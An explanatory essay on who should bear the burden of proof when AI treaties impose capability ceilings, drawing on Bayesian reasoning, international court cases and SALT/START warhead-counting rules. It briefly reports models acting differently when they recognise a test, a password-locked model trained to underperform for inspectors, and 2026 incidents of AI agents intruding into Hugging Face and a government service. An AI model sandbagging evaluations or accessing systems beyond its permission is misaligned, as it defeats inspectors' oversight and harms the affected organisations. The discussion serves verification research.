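# Burden of proof in AI treaties when the absence of a capability cannot be verified

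## Why absence is harder to show than ability

An international treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) could restrict what states do with their AI systems, for instance by forbidding any attack that no human has approved. It could also limit what the systems are able to do. A state that complies with such a limit, called a *capability ceiling*, can rarely prove that it does. Its models may fail every test an inspector sets, but the inspector may still reasonably wonder whether a better test, or a model kept elsewhere, would have given a different result. The drafters therefore have to decide in advance what the parties will assume when the evidence is insufficient, and which party has to provide more.

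A ceiling on AI ability directly limits what states want to prevent. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, lists abilities that states might ban outright or reserve for governments, among them the ability to produce chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber weapons. The main alternative is to cap the inputs to AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed an agreement in which a group of states led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs. But Harack and colleagues plan for the possibility that better algorithms will drastically raise what a given amount of computing power can produce, and in that case a fixed cap on training will slowly come to permit what it was meant to prevent. A ceiling on ability avoids this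 problem but is much harder to check, because abilities are harder to count than chips.

### The running case

Suppose two rival states, A and B, have a treaty whose only operative rule is that neither may have a model able to do task X unaided. Task X could be breaking into a well-defended computer network with no human help after the opening instruction. A is the *inspected state*, whose compliance is in question, and B is the *verifier*, which judges it. An international body could also serve as the verifier, and in a reciprocal treaty each state would hold both roles. A has declared one advanced model, M, and we assume for now that A is honest.

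Even that sentence leaves choices open. "Able" could mean succeeding once in a hundred tries or most of the time. "Unaided" may or may not cover a model with a web browser, or five hundred copies of a model working together. The treaty text would have to fix a success rate, a set of tools and a budget of time and money, and the result would look a lot like a test score. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) caution that a state could robustly verify that a model scores below some threshold and still need a separate analysis of whether the threshold deals with the danger that prompted it.

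### One success, many failures

B's inspectors can establish that M is able to do X by watching it do X. They will want a repeat, to rule out luck or a hidden human helper, but they need no theory of what M might do under other conditions. Similarly, Harack and colleagues point out that the established way for a state to prove that it has nuclear weapons is to detonate one.

Failures prove much less. The best performance the inspectors have seen shows that M can do at least that much, which is a *lower bound* on its ability. To show compliance, A needs an *upper bound*, a level that M's true ability does not exceed. No run of the model measures an upper bound directly, so somebody has to argue for one. The argument rests on *elicitation*, the effort to draw out the most a model can do through prompting, tools or further training. If the elicitation was thorough, the best observed performance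 is probably close to the most M can do, but otherwise the gap could be large.

Suppose M attempts X 300 times and always fails. If each attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the probability of 300 straight failures is (1 − p)^300, which drops below 5 per cent once p exceeds about 1 per cent. (In general, n failures and no successes put the 95 per cent upper limit on p at roughly 3/n.) So B can be fairly confident that M succeeds less than once in a hundred tries. But if the success rate is just under 1 per cent and A runs M ten thousand times, A can expect nearly a hundred successes when it needs only one.

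The bigger problem is that the 1 per cent figure holds only for the prompts, tools and amount of time used in the test. If a better set-up would have raised the success rate to 60 per cent, all 300 attempts share the same flaw, and B would learn almost nothing from 3,000 more attempts with the same set-up.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much depends on the quality of the tests. Let q be the probability, in B's view before testing, that M could do X under the best possible elicitation. Let m be the chance that the tests would miss that ability if M had it. After a clean run of failures, the probability that M is able becomes

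qm / (qm + 1 − q).

Suppose B starts with a probability of q = 0.3 that the ability is present, and the tests then find nothing. If the tests would miss the ability half the time, B's estimate falls to about 18 per cent. If they would miss it one time in ten, it falls to about 4 per cent. For a given q, the estimate depends only on the miss rate, m. A and B will disagree about m because measuring it would require knowing what the best elicitation would have found, and both can argue their side in good faith.

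An accurate report of failure can mislead even when elicitation is strong. A could give M better tools next month or train it further, making the test result out of date. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. And A might have a second, undeclared model, N, in which case inspectors could test M perfectly and learn nothing about N.

### What each level of access leaves unknown

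How much of this uncertainty B can remove depends on how much access its inspectors have to the model. With *query access*, they can send inputs to M and read its outputs, as any customer would. But they cannot tell whether the model producing those outputs is the one A declared, whether filters are hiding some of its abilities, or what abilities a little further training would bring out.

With *partial access*, the inspectors might see some of M's internal workings, read training records, or retrain a copy through an interface that A controls. This lets them push elicitation further, but A has chosen what they see, and the evidence they need may be in the rest. With *full access*, they get M's code, training data and weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model behaves), and they can modify and retrain it freely. A no longer controls the test, but the inspectors still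 can't use elicitation methods that nobody has invented yet, and they still know nothing about N.

States have reasons to grant far less than full access. Harack and colleagues describe a tradeoff between transparency and security, in which the openness that would demonstrate compliance also gives a rival information it can exploit. If B had M's weights, for example, it could run M itself. A state may therefore refuse access because it has broken the treaty or out of ordinary caution, and outsiders may be unable to tell which, as happened with Iraq in the 1990s.

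### The asymmetric burden of proof

Harack and colleagues write that negative claims carry an "asymmetric burden of proof". Showing that an object or process exists is often straightforward, but showing that it does not exist may take a great deal of varied evidence. They compare the task to proof by exhaustion in formal logic, which establishes a claim by checking every possible case. The problem extends beyond models to the conduct of states. A state can give a credible account of what one research team does, but it would struggle to show that no other team is doing forbidden work. It can also point to its laws, and even to prosecutions under them, without being able to show that it is not secretly overriding them.

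Harack and colleagues describe three ways inspectors can cope with the difficulty of showing absence. First, A declares its models, data centres and research programmes. B can check this list entry by entry because it is finite and each entry is a concrete claim. Second, inspectors look for omissions and inconsistencies, both to find what A left out and to make leaving things out risky. Third, they account for inputs that exist in known and limited amounts. If B can trace the work of nearly all A's AI chips (compute accounting), an undeclared model can use only the remaining capacity.

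Baker and colleagues similarly separate checking that declared uses of computing power follow the rules from checking that no undeclared uses exist. They split the second task into looking for unexplained activity at known data centres and looking for undisclosed data centres.

In the running case, these methods bear mostly on N. A full declaration, a thorough search for gaps and a strict count of chips can together make a hidden second model unlikely, or at least limit its size. They help much less in determining whether M, which B can see, can do X. To rule that ability out by testing, B would have to try every prompt, tool and retraining scheme that anyone might think of, and nobody knows how many there are. Inspectors have decades of practice at ruling out hidden objects, but very little at ruling out hidden abilities in an object they can see.

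### Measurement in 2026

Events in 2026 suggest that abilities are getting harder to measure. In July, an autonomous swarm of 700 OpenAI agents (programs that pursue a goal over many steps without supervision) hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). If inspectors had tested one of these agents on its own, they would have missed whatever the other 699 contributed. Harack and colleagues had already listed "aggregate models" among the open challenges in evaluating AI. In June, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Both incidents raise the lower bound on what such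 systems can do, but they don't help anyone set an upper bound.

The computing power used for each attempt also matters. Harack and colleagues point to the shift towards "reasoning models", whose performance may depend much more on computing power at the time of use than that of earlier models did. The same model can then do badly with little computing power and well with a lot, and B has to guess how much A would be willing to use. Two incidents and a change in model design don't establish a trend, but each new way of combining models, equipping them or supplying them with computing power adds to the conditions that a tester must cover before an upper bound is credible.

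### Burden, standard and presumption

Suppose the inspections are over and no further evidence is coming. M has failed all 300 attempts, and both sides accept an 18 per cent chance that it can do X. The decision on whether A is in compliance now depends on three rules that people often confuse with one another.

The party that bears the *burden of proof* must produce evidence, and loses if that evidence is insufficient. If A bears it, A must show that M cannot do X or face the consequences of a breach. If B bears it, A continues as before unless B shows that M can do X.

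The *standard of proof* is how probable a claim must be before the parties act on it. If A bears the burden and its evidence makes its inability 82 per cent probable, A fails at a standard of 95 per cent but passes at 80 per cent. Certainty is not a realistic standard even for missiles. Harack and colleagues cite US Secretary of State George Shultz's 1988 testimony on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty with the Soviet Union: "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification." Shultz still judged the treaty's layers of procedures effective.

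The *default presumption* is what the parties treat as true until someone brings enough evidence against it. They might presume that M can do X, or that A's declaration is accurate. If the standard of proof is 95 per cent in both directions, B cannot establish ability at 18 per cent and A cannot establish inability at 82 per cent, so the presumption alone decides the case. The same would be true whenever the probability of ability was between 5 and 95 per cent. With a capability ceiling, most disputed cases could easily fall in that range.

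A presumption usually settles who carries the burden of proof at the outset, but not always. For example, the parties could presume that A is compliant but still require A to hand over records, and reverse the presumption if A refuses. Baker and colleagues note a precedent in nuclear non-proliferation, where others may presume that an uncooperative state has committed a substantive violation. They add that a treaty could make the refusal itself a procedural violation, so nobody would have to guess what the refusal conceals.

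### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China make the world's most powerful models, so a capability ceiling would achieve little without them. No such ceiling is in force between them. By early December 2026, they had agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other of incidents. According to the United States, they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions.

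Lim and Kok write that Presidents Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it. The two presidents did so in September, during Xi's visit to Washington. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and a communication channel for incidents. Xinhua, China's state news agency, gave a matching account in *Urgent* (2026). Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel. In mid-November, EconoTimes could still find no public statement of the threshold or of who would staff the channel.

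The item closest to capability is a plan to compare testing methods. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes observed that China's public summary of the dialogue did not list that topic. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) describes the exchanges as involving no commitment to slow AI development. Exchanging practices also falls short of adopting a common test, and until the two governments have one, they have no agreed meaning for "able to do X".

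The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026), but the two leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The next day Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the Chinese readout, Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). The readout contains no military undertaking and no limit on ability. More than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the military understanding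 would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The understanding is a rule about use, so either country could obey it while owning a model of any ability. The presidents were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The US and Chinese governments have not turned their broad goals for AI into concrete claims that each could check. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published five days after the Shenzhen meeting, examines how they could do so. The paper adds that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

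On 8 September, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, formally accused six Chinese firms, among them DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" of distillation (training a model on another model's output). The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware. Lim and Kok report that Beijing called the accusation "groundless". The two countries have no agreed rule on who must produce evidence for such a charge or how strong it must be, and China has no agreed procedure for clearing its firms if the charge is false.

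## How the costs of error set the burden of proof

The strength of evidence needed for such a charge should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. In the running case, B can make two kinds of mistake. It can act against A when A has kept to the ceiling (a *false accusation*), or it can fail to notice, until it is too late to respond, that A has crossed the ceiling (an *undetected breakout*). A stricter standard of proof makes false accusations less likely and undetected breakouts more likely. Simple decision theory shows how to balance the two risks.

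### A threshold from two costs

Let P be the probability that A is in violation, given all the evidence B has. Let F be the cost of a false accusation and M the cost of a missed breakout. If B treats A as a violator, it is wrong with probability 1 − P, so the expected cost is (1 − P)F. If B treats A as compliant, the expected cost is PM. Treating A as a violator is therefore the cheaper choice when PM > (1 − P)F, which rearranges to

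P > F / (F + M).

Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare call the trial version of this rule "Kaplan's formula", in which the harm of acquitting a guilty person replaces M.

The cost M is the extra harm from B leaving a violator alone rather than responding, and F is the extra harm from B acting against an honest state rather than leaving it alone. If no response could stop A or limit the damage, M would be zero, however dangerous the model.

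The threshold depends only on how harmful a missed breakout is relative to a false accusation. If they are equally harmful, the threshold is 50 per cent, the "more likely than not" standard of American civil trials. A 95 per cent standard makes sense only if a false accusation is 19 times as harmful as a missed breakout. If a missed breakout is 50 times as harmful as a false accusation, the threshold falls to about 2 per cent. Kaplow, a Harvard legal economist, points out in *Burden of Proof* (2012) that multiplying both harms by the same factor leaves the threshold unchanged. So arguing that the stakes in AI are enormous isn't enough to justify a low threshold, because a false accusation between nuclear-armed rivals could also do enormous harm.

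### Two tests of an honest state

Suppose that before any inspection, B thinks there is a 5 per cent probability that A has crossed the ceiling. This estimate is B's *prior*. A "test" here means a full inspection of the model and the records around it, ending in either a flag or a clean result. A compliant state can be flagged if, for example, its chip records have innocent gaps. Suppose also that a good test flags 90 per cent of violators, a weak test flags 30 per cent, and both flag 10 per cent of compliant states.

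Among 1,000 states in A's position, 50 would be violators and 950 compliers. The good test flags 45 violators and 95 compliers, so a flagged state has a 45 in 140, or about 32 per cent, probability of being a violator. The test gives clean results to 5 violators and 855 compliers, so a clean result lowers the probability to about 0.6 per cent. The weak test flags 15 violators and the same 95 compliers, so the probability after a flag is about 14 per cent. It gives clean results to 35 violators and 855 compliers, so the probability after a clean result is still 3.9 per cent.

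If M is 50 times F, the threshold is about 2 per cent, and B's prior of 5 per cent is already above it. Without any tests, B should treat A as a violator, so A bears the burden of proof even though B thinks A is 95 per cent likely to be honest. In general, the burden falls on the inspected state when the prior is above the threshold, and on the verifier when it is below.

An honest A has a nine in ten chance of a clean result on the good test, which would clear it. With the weak test, even a clean result leaves a 3.9 per cent probability that A is in violation, almost twice the threshold. B would treat A as a violator whatever the result, so running the test is pointless. If only the weak test is available, an honest A is under *permanent suspicion*, because no evidence it can produce will clear it.

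Kaplow (2013) shows in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules* that various legal standards amount to a cut-off on the strength of the evidence. Strength is measured by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the accused is guilty divided by its probability if the accused is innocent. In the example, B should treat A as a violator unless that ratio is below 0.38. A clean result has a ratio of 0.11 on the good test and 0.78 on the weak one, so only the good test can clear A. If a test still flags 10 per cent of compliers, it must catch at least 66 per cent of violators for a clean result to clear A.

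### Repeating the weak test

An obvious remedy is to run the weak test several times. If each run had its own independent chance of catching a violator, four clean results in a row would bring the probability down to 1.9 per cent, just under the threshold. (About a third of honest states would get at least one false flag along the way.)

But the misses are unlikely to be independent. Suppose that seven in nine violators have a hidden ability that the weak test cannot draw out. The test cannot distinguish these violators from compliers, so it flags a tenth of them by accident, as it does with compliers. It always flags the other two in nine, so the overall catch rate is still 30 per cent. Any violator that passes the first test must therefore have a hidden ability, and it is as likely as a complier to pass again. The probability of a violation stays at 3.9 per cent however many more clean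 results follow.

Harack and colleagues describe how a developer could cause this kind of miss on purpose, by training a model to perform poorly unless the query contains a secret password. Every test run without the password would then miss the capability for the same reason. Inspectors might find the password by examining the training code and data, but that code may be the most sensitive information the developer has.

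Adding a different kind of check can help when repeating the same one cannot. Harack and colleagues give the example of two independent mechanisms, one of which a cheat could get past 20 per cent of the time and the other 5 per cent, so the chance of getting past both is 1 per cent. In the running case, suppose B adds an audit of A's chips that catches 60 per cent of violators and wrongly flags 10 per cent of compliers. A clean audit alone would leave the probability of a violation at 2.3 per cent, which is too high to clear A. Clean results on both the audit and the weak test would lower it to 1.8 per cent, which is low enough.

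That calculation also assumes that the chip audit and the model test fail independently. A state that hides an ability from testers has probably tried to hide its chips as well, so the true figure would be higher than 1.8 per cent. Still, a chip audit is a more independent check than a second run of the same model test, because it fails for different reasons.

### Who sets the prior

The verdict is very sensitive to the assumed prior of 5 per cent. With the threshold still at 2 per cent, A would need no test if the prior were 1 per cent, but if it were above about 15 per cent, an honest A could not clear itself even with the good test. A clean result on the weak test changes the verdict only if the prior is between about 2.0 and 2.5 per cent, and nobody can estimate a rival's intentions that precisely. If B may choose its own prior, it can determine the verdict before any inspection takes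 place.

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) reviewed three kinds of nuclear agreement and found that the strongest verification systems faced at most a few known attempts at serious violation and detected all of them. Earlier, weaker systems of international inspection, designed around declared nuclear facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones.

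That record suggests a low prior probability of cheating, but it omits any violations that nobody discovered. It also comes from treaties with good inspections, and Baker argues that weak verification makes cheating more likely because it deters less and gives each state a reason to cheat first in case the other does. Poor tests would therefore hurt an honest state both by raising the prior probability that it is cheating and by giving it less chance to bring that probability back down.

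Lawyers have long been uneasy about priors. Tribe's *Trial by Mathematics* concluded that others had greatly exaggerated how useful mathematical methods are, both in trials and in designing trial procedures, and that these methods conflict with other important values. Kaplow takes nearly the opposite view on decisions about what to permit in future. In medicine, it would be unimaginable to interpret a test without considering how common the disease is, and Kaplow thinks ignoring priors in these legal decisions would do real harm.

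The medical comparison is of limited help, because doctors can learn how common a disease is from large numbers of patients, while B is judging a single rival. Tribe's objection is persuasive against a tribunal that announces a 3.9 per cent probability of guilt as though it had measured it, but less so against using the formula while drafting the treaty. The drafters could avoid naming a prior by listing the results that clear a state, but the list would still imply one. If they agree that M is 50 times F and that a clean result on the weak test is enough to clear a state, they have in effect agreed to a prior of no more than 2.5 per cent, and it would be better to recognise this before signing.

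### Whether the two costs can be compared

The formula also requires F and M to be measured on the same scale. The MIT notes list among the formula's assumptions that someone can give each outcome a number and that these numbers are comparable between people. In a treaty, the two costs fall largely on different populations. A's people would suffer most from a false accusation, through sanctions or abandoned research, and B's people would suffer most from a missed breakout. No market or court has established how to weigh one population's losses against the other's.

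The table keeps the 5 per cent prior and the two tests, and changes only the ratio of the costs.

| Cost of a missed breakout (M) | Threshold | Results after which B treats A as a violator |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to F | 50% | None |
| 5 times F | 17% | A flag on the good test |
| 50 times F | 2% | Every result except a clean one on the good test |
| 500 times F | 0.2% | Every result |

Two governments could agree on every fact about the model and still be on different rows. Suppose an impartial observer would put M at 50 times F, but B counts only a tenth of the harm from a false accusation because most of it falls on A. For B the ratio is 500 to 1, and even the good test cannot clear A. A has the opposite incentive and may discount a danger that falls mainly on B. There is also good-faith disagreement about how large M is for AI, which depends on how much damage a state could do with a short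 lead.

A reciprocal treaty reduces the bias somewhat, because each state will be the accuser in some disputes and the accused in others, and a threshold that favors it in one dispute may hurt it in another. The bias falls most when the two states are evenly matched. A state that leads in AI may expect to face most of the accusations and want a high threshold, while the state behind it wants a low one.

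Harack and colleagues treat the required level of certainty as a political choice, to be weighed against time, cost and security risks. They say states can adjust many of the verification tools to provide more or less certainty. Better tests would also make disagreements about the ratio of M to F matter less. With the weak test, a clean result clears A only if M is less than about 24 times F. With the good test, the limit rises to 171 times F. Two governments that put the ratio at 20 and 150 would therefore disagree about whether a clean result on the weak test clears A, but would agree that a clean result on the good test does.

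The harm from an error also depends on the response. An extra inspection would harm an honest state much less than sanctions would, so it could reasonably require less evidence.

### How the rule changes behaviour

So far the example has taken A's conduct as fixed, but A will know the rule when it decides whether to comply. Kaplow argues that the best evidence threshold for penalizing past conduct depends on how people respond to it. A slightly lower threshold deters some harmful acts but also "chills" some harmless ones, meaning that people give them up for fear of a mistaken penalty. The probability that a particular defendant is guilty has almost no direct bearing on which threshold is best.

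Decisions about future conduct, such as whether to license a driver or approve a drug, are different. The official is in much the same position as a doctor choosing a treatment, and the probability and the two costs do determine the answer. F/(F + M) is a rule for decisions of this kind. Kaplow adds that many real decisions mix the two kinds. Taking away a drunk driver's licence, for example, both punishes the driver and keeps a danger off the road. A finding against A would also be a mixture, since B wants to stop the use of a model that may already exist and to discourage A from building the next one.

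The example looks rather different in this light. With the weak test and a 2 per cent threshold, B treats A as a violator whatever the result. A gains nothing by complying, at least as far as B's response is concerned, and might as well build the forbidden model. If the threshold were 10 per cent instead, B would act only on a flag. A violator would then face a response 30 per cent of the time and a complier 10 per cent of the time, which gives A at least some reason to comply. With a test this poor, the stricter standard of proof deters more. The 2 per cent rule has the lower expected cost only if the prior stays at 5 per cent, and the rule itself could push the prior up. (The good test does not have this problem. At the 2 per cent threshold, B acts against 90 per cent of violators and 10 per cent of compliers.)

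Kaplow recommends a low threshold of proof where harmful acts do extreme damage and are easy to deter, and where the threshold would discourage little useful activity. Breaches of a ceiling on AI may well do extreme damage, but a low threshold would probably discourage useful work too, because the skills needed to break into a computer network overlap heavily with those needed to find and repair its weaknesses. A state that feared being wrongly flagged for a violation might keep its models far below the ceiling and lose defensive tools it was entitled to have, or it might refuse to join the treaty.

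A high threshold doesn't reliably protect the innocent either. Suppose inspectors investigate only after an incident, such as a major intrusion by an unknown attacker. If the high threshold leads more states to cheat, incidents and investigations will increase, and innocent states will come under suspicion more often. Kaplow considers it plausible, though not certain, that mistaken findings could therefore rise overall.

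### Where international law starts

If a treaty has no rule on proof, a tribunal would probably follow the general practice of international courts, which differs greatly from a 2 per cent threshold. The party that asserts a fact normally has to prove it. In a dispute over the ceiling, B would be asserting that A has a forbidden model, so B would bear the burden.

A holds most of the evidence, which creates a difficulty for B. The International Court of Justice faced a similar one in *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949). In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and Britain reported 44 dead and 42 injured. Britain alleged, among other things, that two Yugoslav warships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. Its main witness had seen mines being loaded onto two Yugoslav vessels shortly before the explosions. The Court ruled that this was not enough, because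 a charge of "such exceptional gravity" required more certainty.

Britain's fallback argument was that Albania must at least have known about the mines. The judges held that a state's control of its territory does not by itself shift the burden of proof. But because that control often keeps the victim from obtaining direct proof, they allowed the victim "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". The inferences still had to leave no room for reasonable doubt. The judges added that a state in Albania's position may have to give an explanation and cannot merely claim ignorance.

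Britain won on this point because the Court concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge. Albania had been watching the channel closely and had fired towards passing ships. After the minefield was discovered, it protested about the British minesweepers but not about the mines, and it opened no inquiry. Naval experts sent by the Court found that the minelayers would have needed at least two hours and would have passed within about 500 metres of the shore. On a moonless night, observers at a lookout post saw and heard a motor ship without lights from farther away than that.

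An editorial comment on the judgment, also titled *Corfu Channel Case*, argued that the freer use of inference had in practice shifted the burden of proof. Under an AI ceiling, the same use of inference would let B build a case from unexplained chips, power use or purchases, and A could not answer simply by saying that it knew nothing about them. But in Corfu Channel the mines had already exploded, and the only open question was who knew about them. In a dispute over the ceiling, the existence of the forbidden ability would be in doubt, because unexplained chips could be used for a hidden model able to do X, or for a weather model or a military project that breaks no rule.

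"No reasonable doubt" is also a very demanding standard. The Court gave no number, but if the standard means 95 per cent, B would need three independent flags on the good test to meet it. The first would bring the probability to 32 per cent and the second to 81 per cent. That standard suits a court deciding whether a state should pay for past harm, but it is much less suitable for a government trying to prevent future harm.

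B might reply that when the danger is grave enough, the state creating it should have to prove that its activity is safe. Argentina made a similar argument at the International Court of Justice in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), a dispute with Uruguay over mills on their shared river. It argued that the precautionary approach in the two countries' 1975 agreement reversed the burden of proof, and that the agreement placed the burden equally on both sides. The court rejected both arguments. It held that precaution might be relevant to interpreting the agreement but did not therefore reverse the burden. It still expected Uruguay, as the respondent, to cooperate by providing the evidence it had.

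Some of the law may be moving in Argentina's direction. Kandala (2024), in *Contemporary International Environmental Law*, observes a shift in how that field allocates the burden of proving that an activity is harmless. But drafters who want A to bear the burden would be unwise to rely on this shift. After *Pulp Mills*, a preamble about the catastrophic risks of AI probably would not reverse the burden, so the operative text would have to. If the treaty provides that no party may possess a model able to do X, B has to prove that A has one, whereas a requirement that each party demonstrate that its models cannot do X puts the burden on A.

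## Presuming capability until inability is shown

The parties must agree on four things before they can apply a clause that puts the burden on A. The trigger is an observable event that starts the process, such as a training run above a certain size. The attributed capability is what they then assume the model can do. The rebuttal is the evidence that would make them drop that assumption, and the consequence is what A must do if its evidence falls short.

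In the running case, the clause could work as follows. A trains M with more computing power than the trigger level, so both states treat M as able to do X, although nobody has seen it succeed. A then has 90 days to hand over agreed kinds of evidence that M cannot do X. If that evidence is insufficient, A must put M under joint guard or delete it. The rule is workable because the two states can complete these steps without ever finding out whether M can do X, but this also means that A may have to give up sole control of M or delete it even when A truthfully says that M cannot do X.

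### Warheads that nobody could see

American and Soviet negotiators adopted a presumption of this kind in the 1970s. Both countries had learned to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. These warheads are called MIRVs (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles). The SALT II treaty, signed in 1979, limited the number of launchers for missiles that carried them, but satellites could not show whether a missile in its silo carried one warhead or ten. *The START Proposal* (Lowenthal 1982), a report for the US Congress, described physical inspection as the only sure way to find out. The Soviet Union would probably have refused inspection, and the United States might have too. Inspectors would also have had to return repeatedly, because a state could change the number of warheads after they left.

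The negotiators based the counting rule on flight tests because these, unlike silos, were visible. Under the treaty (State Department archived text, 1979), a missile type that had flown with two or more independently aimed warheads counted as a multiple-warhead type, even if it had also flown with one. Three Soviet land-based types, the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19, had flown both ways. If either side had developed and tested a type of launcher for such missiles, every launcher of that type also counted, except test and training launchers. The rule's slogan was "once MIRVed, all MIRVed".

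The rule for launchers caused the most trouble at two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk. *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)*, sent to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger in 1976, reports that the fields had 180 launchers, all of the kind Americans associated with the SS-19. Intelligence indicated that some of them held the SS-11, which had no independently aimed warheads (MIRVs), but the Americans had no hard evidence of how many. Soviet negotiators maintained that most of the launchers held missiles without MIRVs.

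A year later, Soviet Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko told President Jimmy Carter that the American doubts about the two fields were "artificially contrived", because satellites could tell the two kinds of launcher apart. But according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Gromyko agreed to count all the launchers in both fields towards a limit of 820, a decision he called "quite painful". In exchange, the Soviet Union expected to be free to put multiple warheads on its heaviest missiles. If the Soviet description of the mix was accurate and still held, at least 91 of the 820 places, or 11 per cent, went to missiles without MIRVs.

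SALT II let a country rebut a similar presumption for aircraft. An aircraft of a heavy-bomber type did not count as a heavy bomber if it had "functionally related observable differences", meaning visible features which indicated that it could not do a heavy bomber's job. These features had to relate to what the aircraft could do, so a new coat of paint would not have been enough. The Soviet Union promised to give such features to 31 Myasishchev tanker aircraft. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union ratified SALT II, but both honoured its terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

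### START I and the 40 per cent floor

SALT II's launcher limits depended on whether each missile type counted as a multiple-warhead type, although the two sides also recorded agreed warhead numbers for those types. START I, which they signed in 1991, capped each side at 6,000 warheads, so they had to assign each missile a number of warheads that counted towards the cap. For existing types, they wrote an agreed number into a database. Under the basic rule for new types, as given in Equipo Nizkor's online copy of START I, the number is the most warheads that the type has carried in a flight test.

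That rule gives a state an obvious reason to test a missile with fewer warheads than it can carry. One trick would have been to have the missile go through the motions of releasing a warhead without letting anything go. The drafters counted each of those motions as a warhead. They also set a minimum, based on weight, for new types that had either a single warhead or a multiple-warhead front section of an existing design. (For a fundamentally new design, the highest number tested applied until the parties agreed on something else.)

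The minimum depends on the missile's *throw-weight*, which is the total weight of its warheads, the mechanism that dispenses them, and any decoys. The steps are to take 40 per cent of the throw-weight, divide by the weight of the lightest warhead flown on that type, and go down to the next whole number. For a throw-weight of 2,100 kg and a 200 kg warhead, this gives

0.40 × 2,100 = 840, and 840 / 200 = 4.2, so at least 4 warheads.

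A state that had tested this missile with two warheads would have to count it as carrying four. If it had tested the missile with six, the number would be six. (Read literally, the treaty requires the nearest whole number *smaller* than the result, so a result of exactly 4 would give 3.)

The minimum still depended partly on what the state chose to reveal. It would be 8 warheads if the lightest warhead ever flown on this missile weighed 100 kg, but 2 if the state had flown only 400 kg warheads.

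The figure of 40 per cent was a compromise. Modern missiles used roughly half their throw-weight for warheads, according to the American commentary on the treaty, available as the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*. But some less efficient Soviet designs may have used less than half, and the Soviet Union insisted on 40 per cent so that those missiles would not be counted as carrying more warheads than they could. In the example, a figure of 50 per cent would have given a minimum of 5. The lower figure could leave an efficient missile with room for one warhead more than its count, though the treaty forbade the owner to add it.

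For bombers, by contrast, the parties knowingly allowed an undercount. The treaty counted each of the first 150 American bombers with long-range nuclear cruise missiles as ten warheads, but let each carry up to 20. That left room for 1,500 uncounted weapons, and a similar rule left room for 1,440 on the Soviet side. An attributed number can therefore be a figure that both sides find tolerable rather than anyone's best estimate.

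START I also provides an example of a successful rebuttal. In 1987 the two governments attributed seven warheads to the SS-N-18, a Soviet submarine missile. In late 1990 Soviet officials reported that they had reduced every SS-N-18 to three warheads and destroyed all the platforms designed to hold seven. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze confirmed this in a letter, adding that the remaining front ends could not carry more than three. The United States agreed to count three, but the four warheads subtracted from each missile counted toward the maximum of 1,250 that each side could subtract through such reductions. For later reductions, the treaty sometimes required a state to destroy the old platforms but provided no way to verify that it had.

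When a state's rebuttal failed under START I, the state had a higher count and had to make room for it elsewhere under the cap, but nobody had to accuse it of cheating. New START, the 2010 successor, counted actual loads instead. The treaty between A and B, however, allows no models that can do X, so attributing X to M amounts to finding A in violation unless the drafters provide a milder consequence.

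### Two ways to attribute an AI capability

The simplest equivalent for AI is to attribute to M the best result that any version of it has achieved. This requires a definition of a "type" of model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide one possible definition, which treats everything a company develops from one large initial training run as the same model. Under that definition, if one fine-tuned version of M did X once, every version would count as able to do X.

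This approach relies on solid evidence, since a success is hard to dispute. But it worked for missiles partly because their owners had to test them where the other side could see. Lowenthal cites testimony by US Defense Secretary Harold Brown that a new weapon needs 20 to 30 tests before it is reliable, and that the United States could monitor enough of them. A can test M thousands of times inside a data centre without B seeing any of the tests. A state that tests thoroughly and reports the results would therefore be credited with more capability than one that tests in secret or not at all.

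Carter raised a related problem with Gromyko. A state could test a new missile and later fit it with multiple warheads already tested on another type. Similarly, A could show inspectors M working alone and later connect it to better tools or hundreds of other agents.

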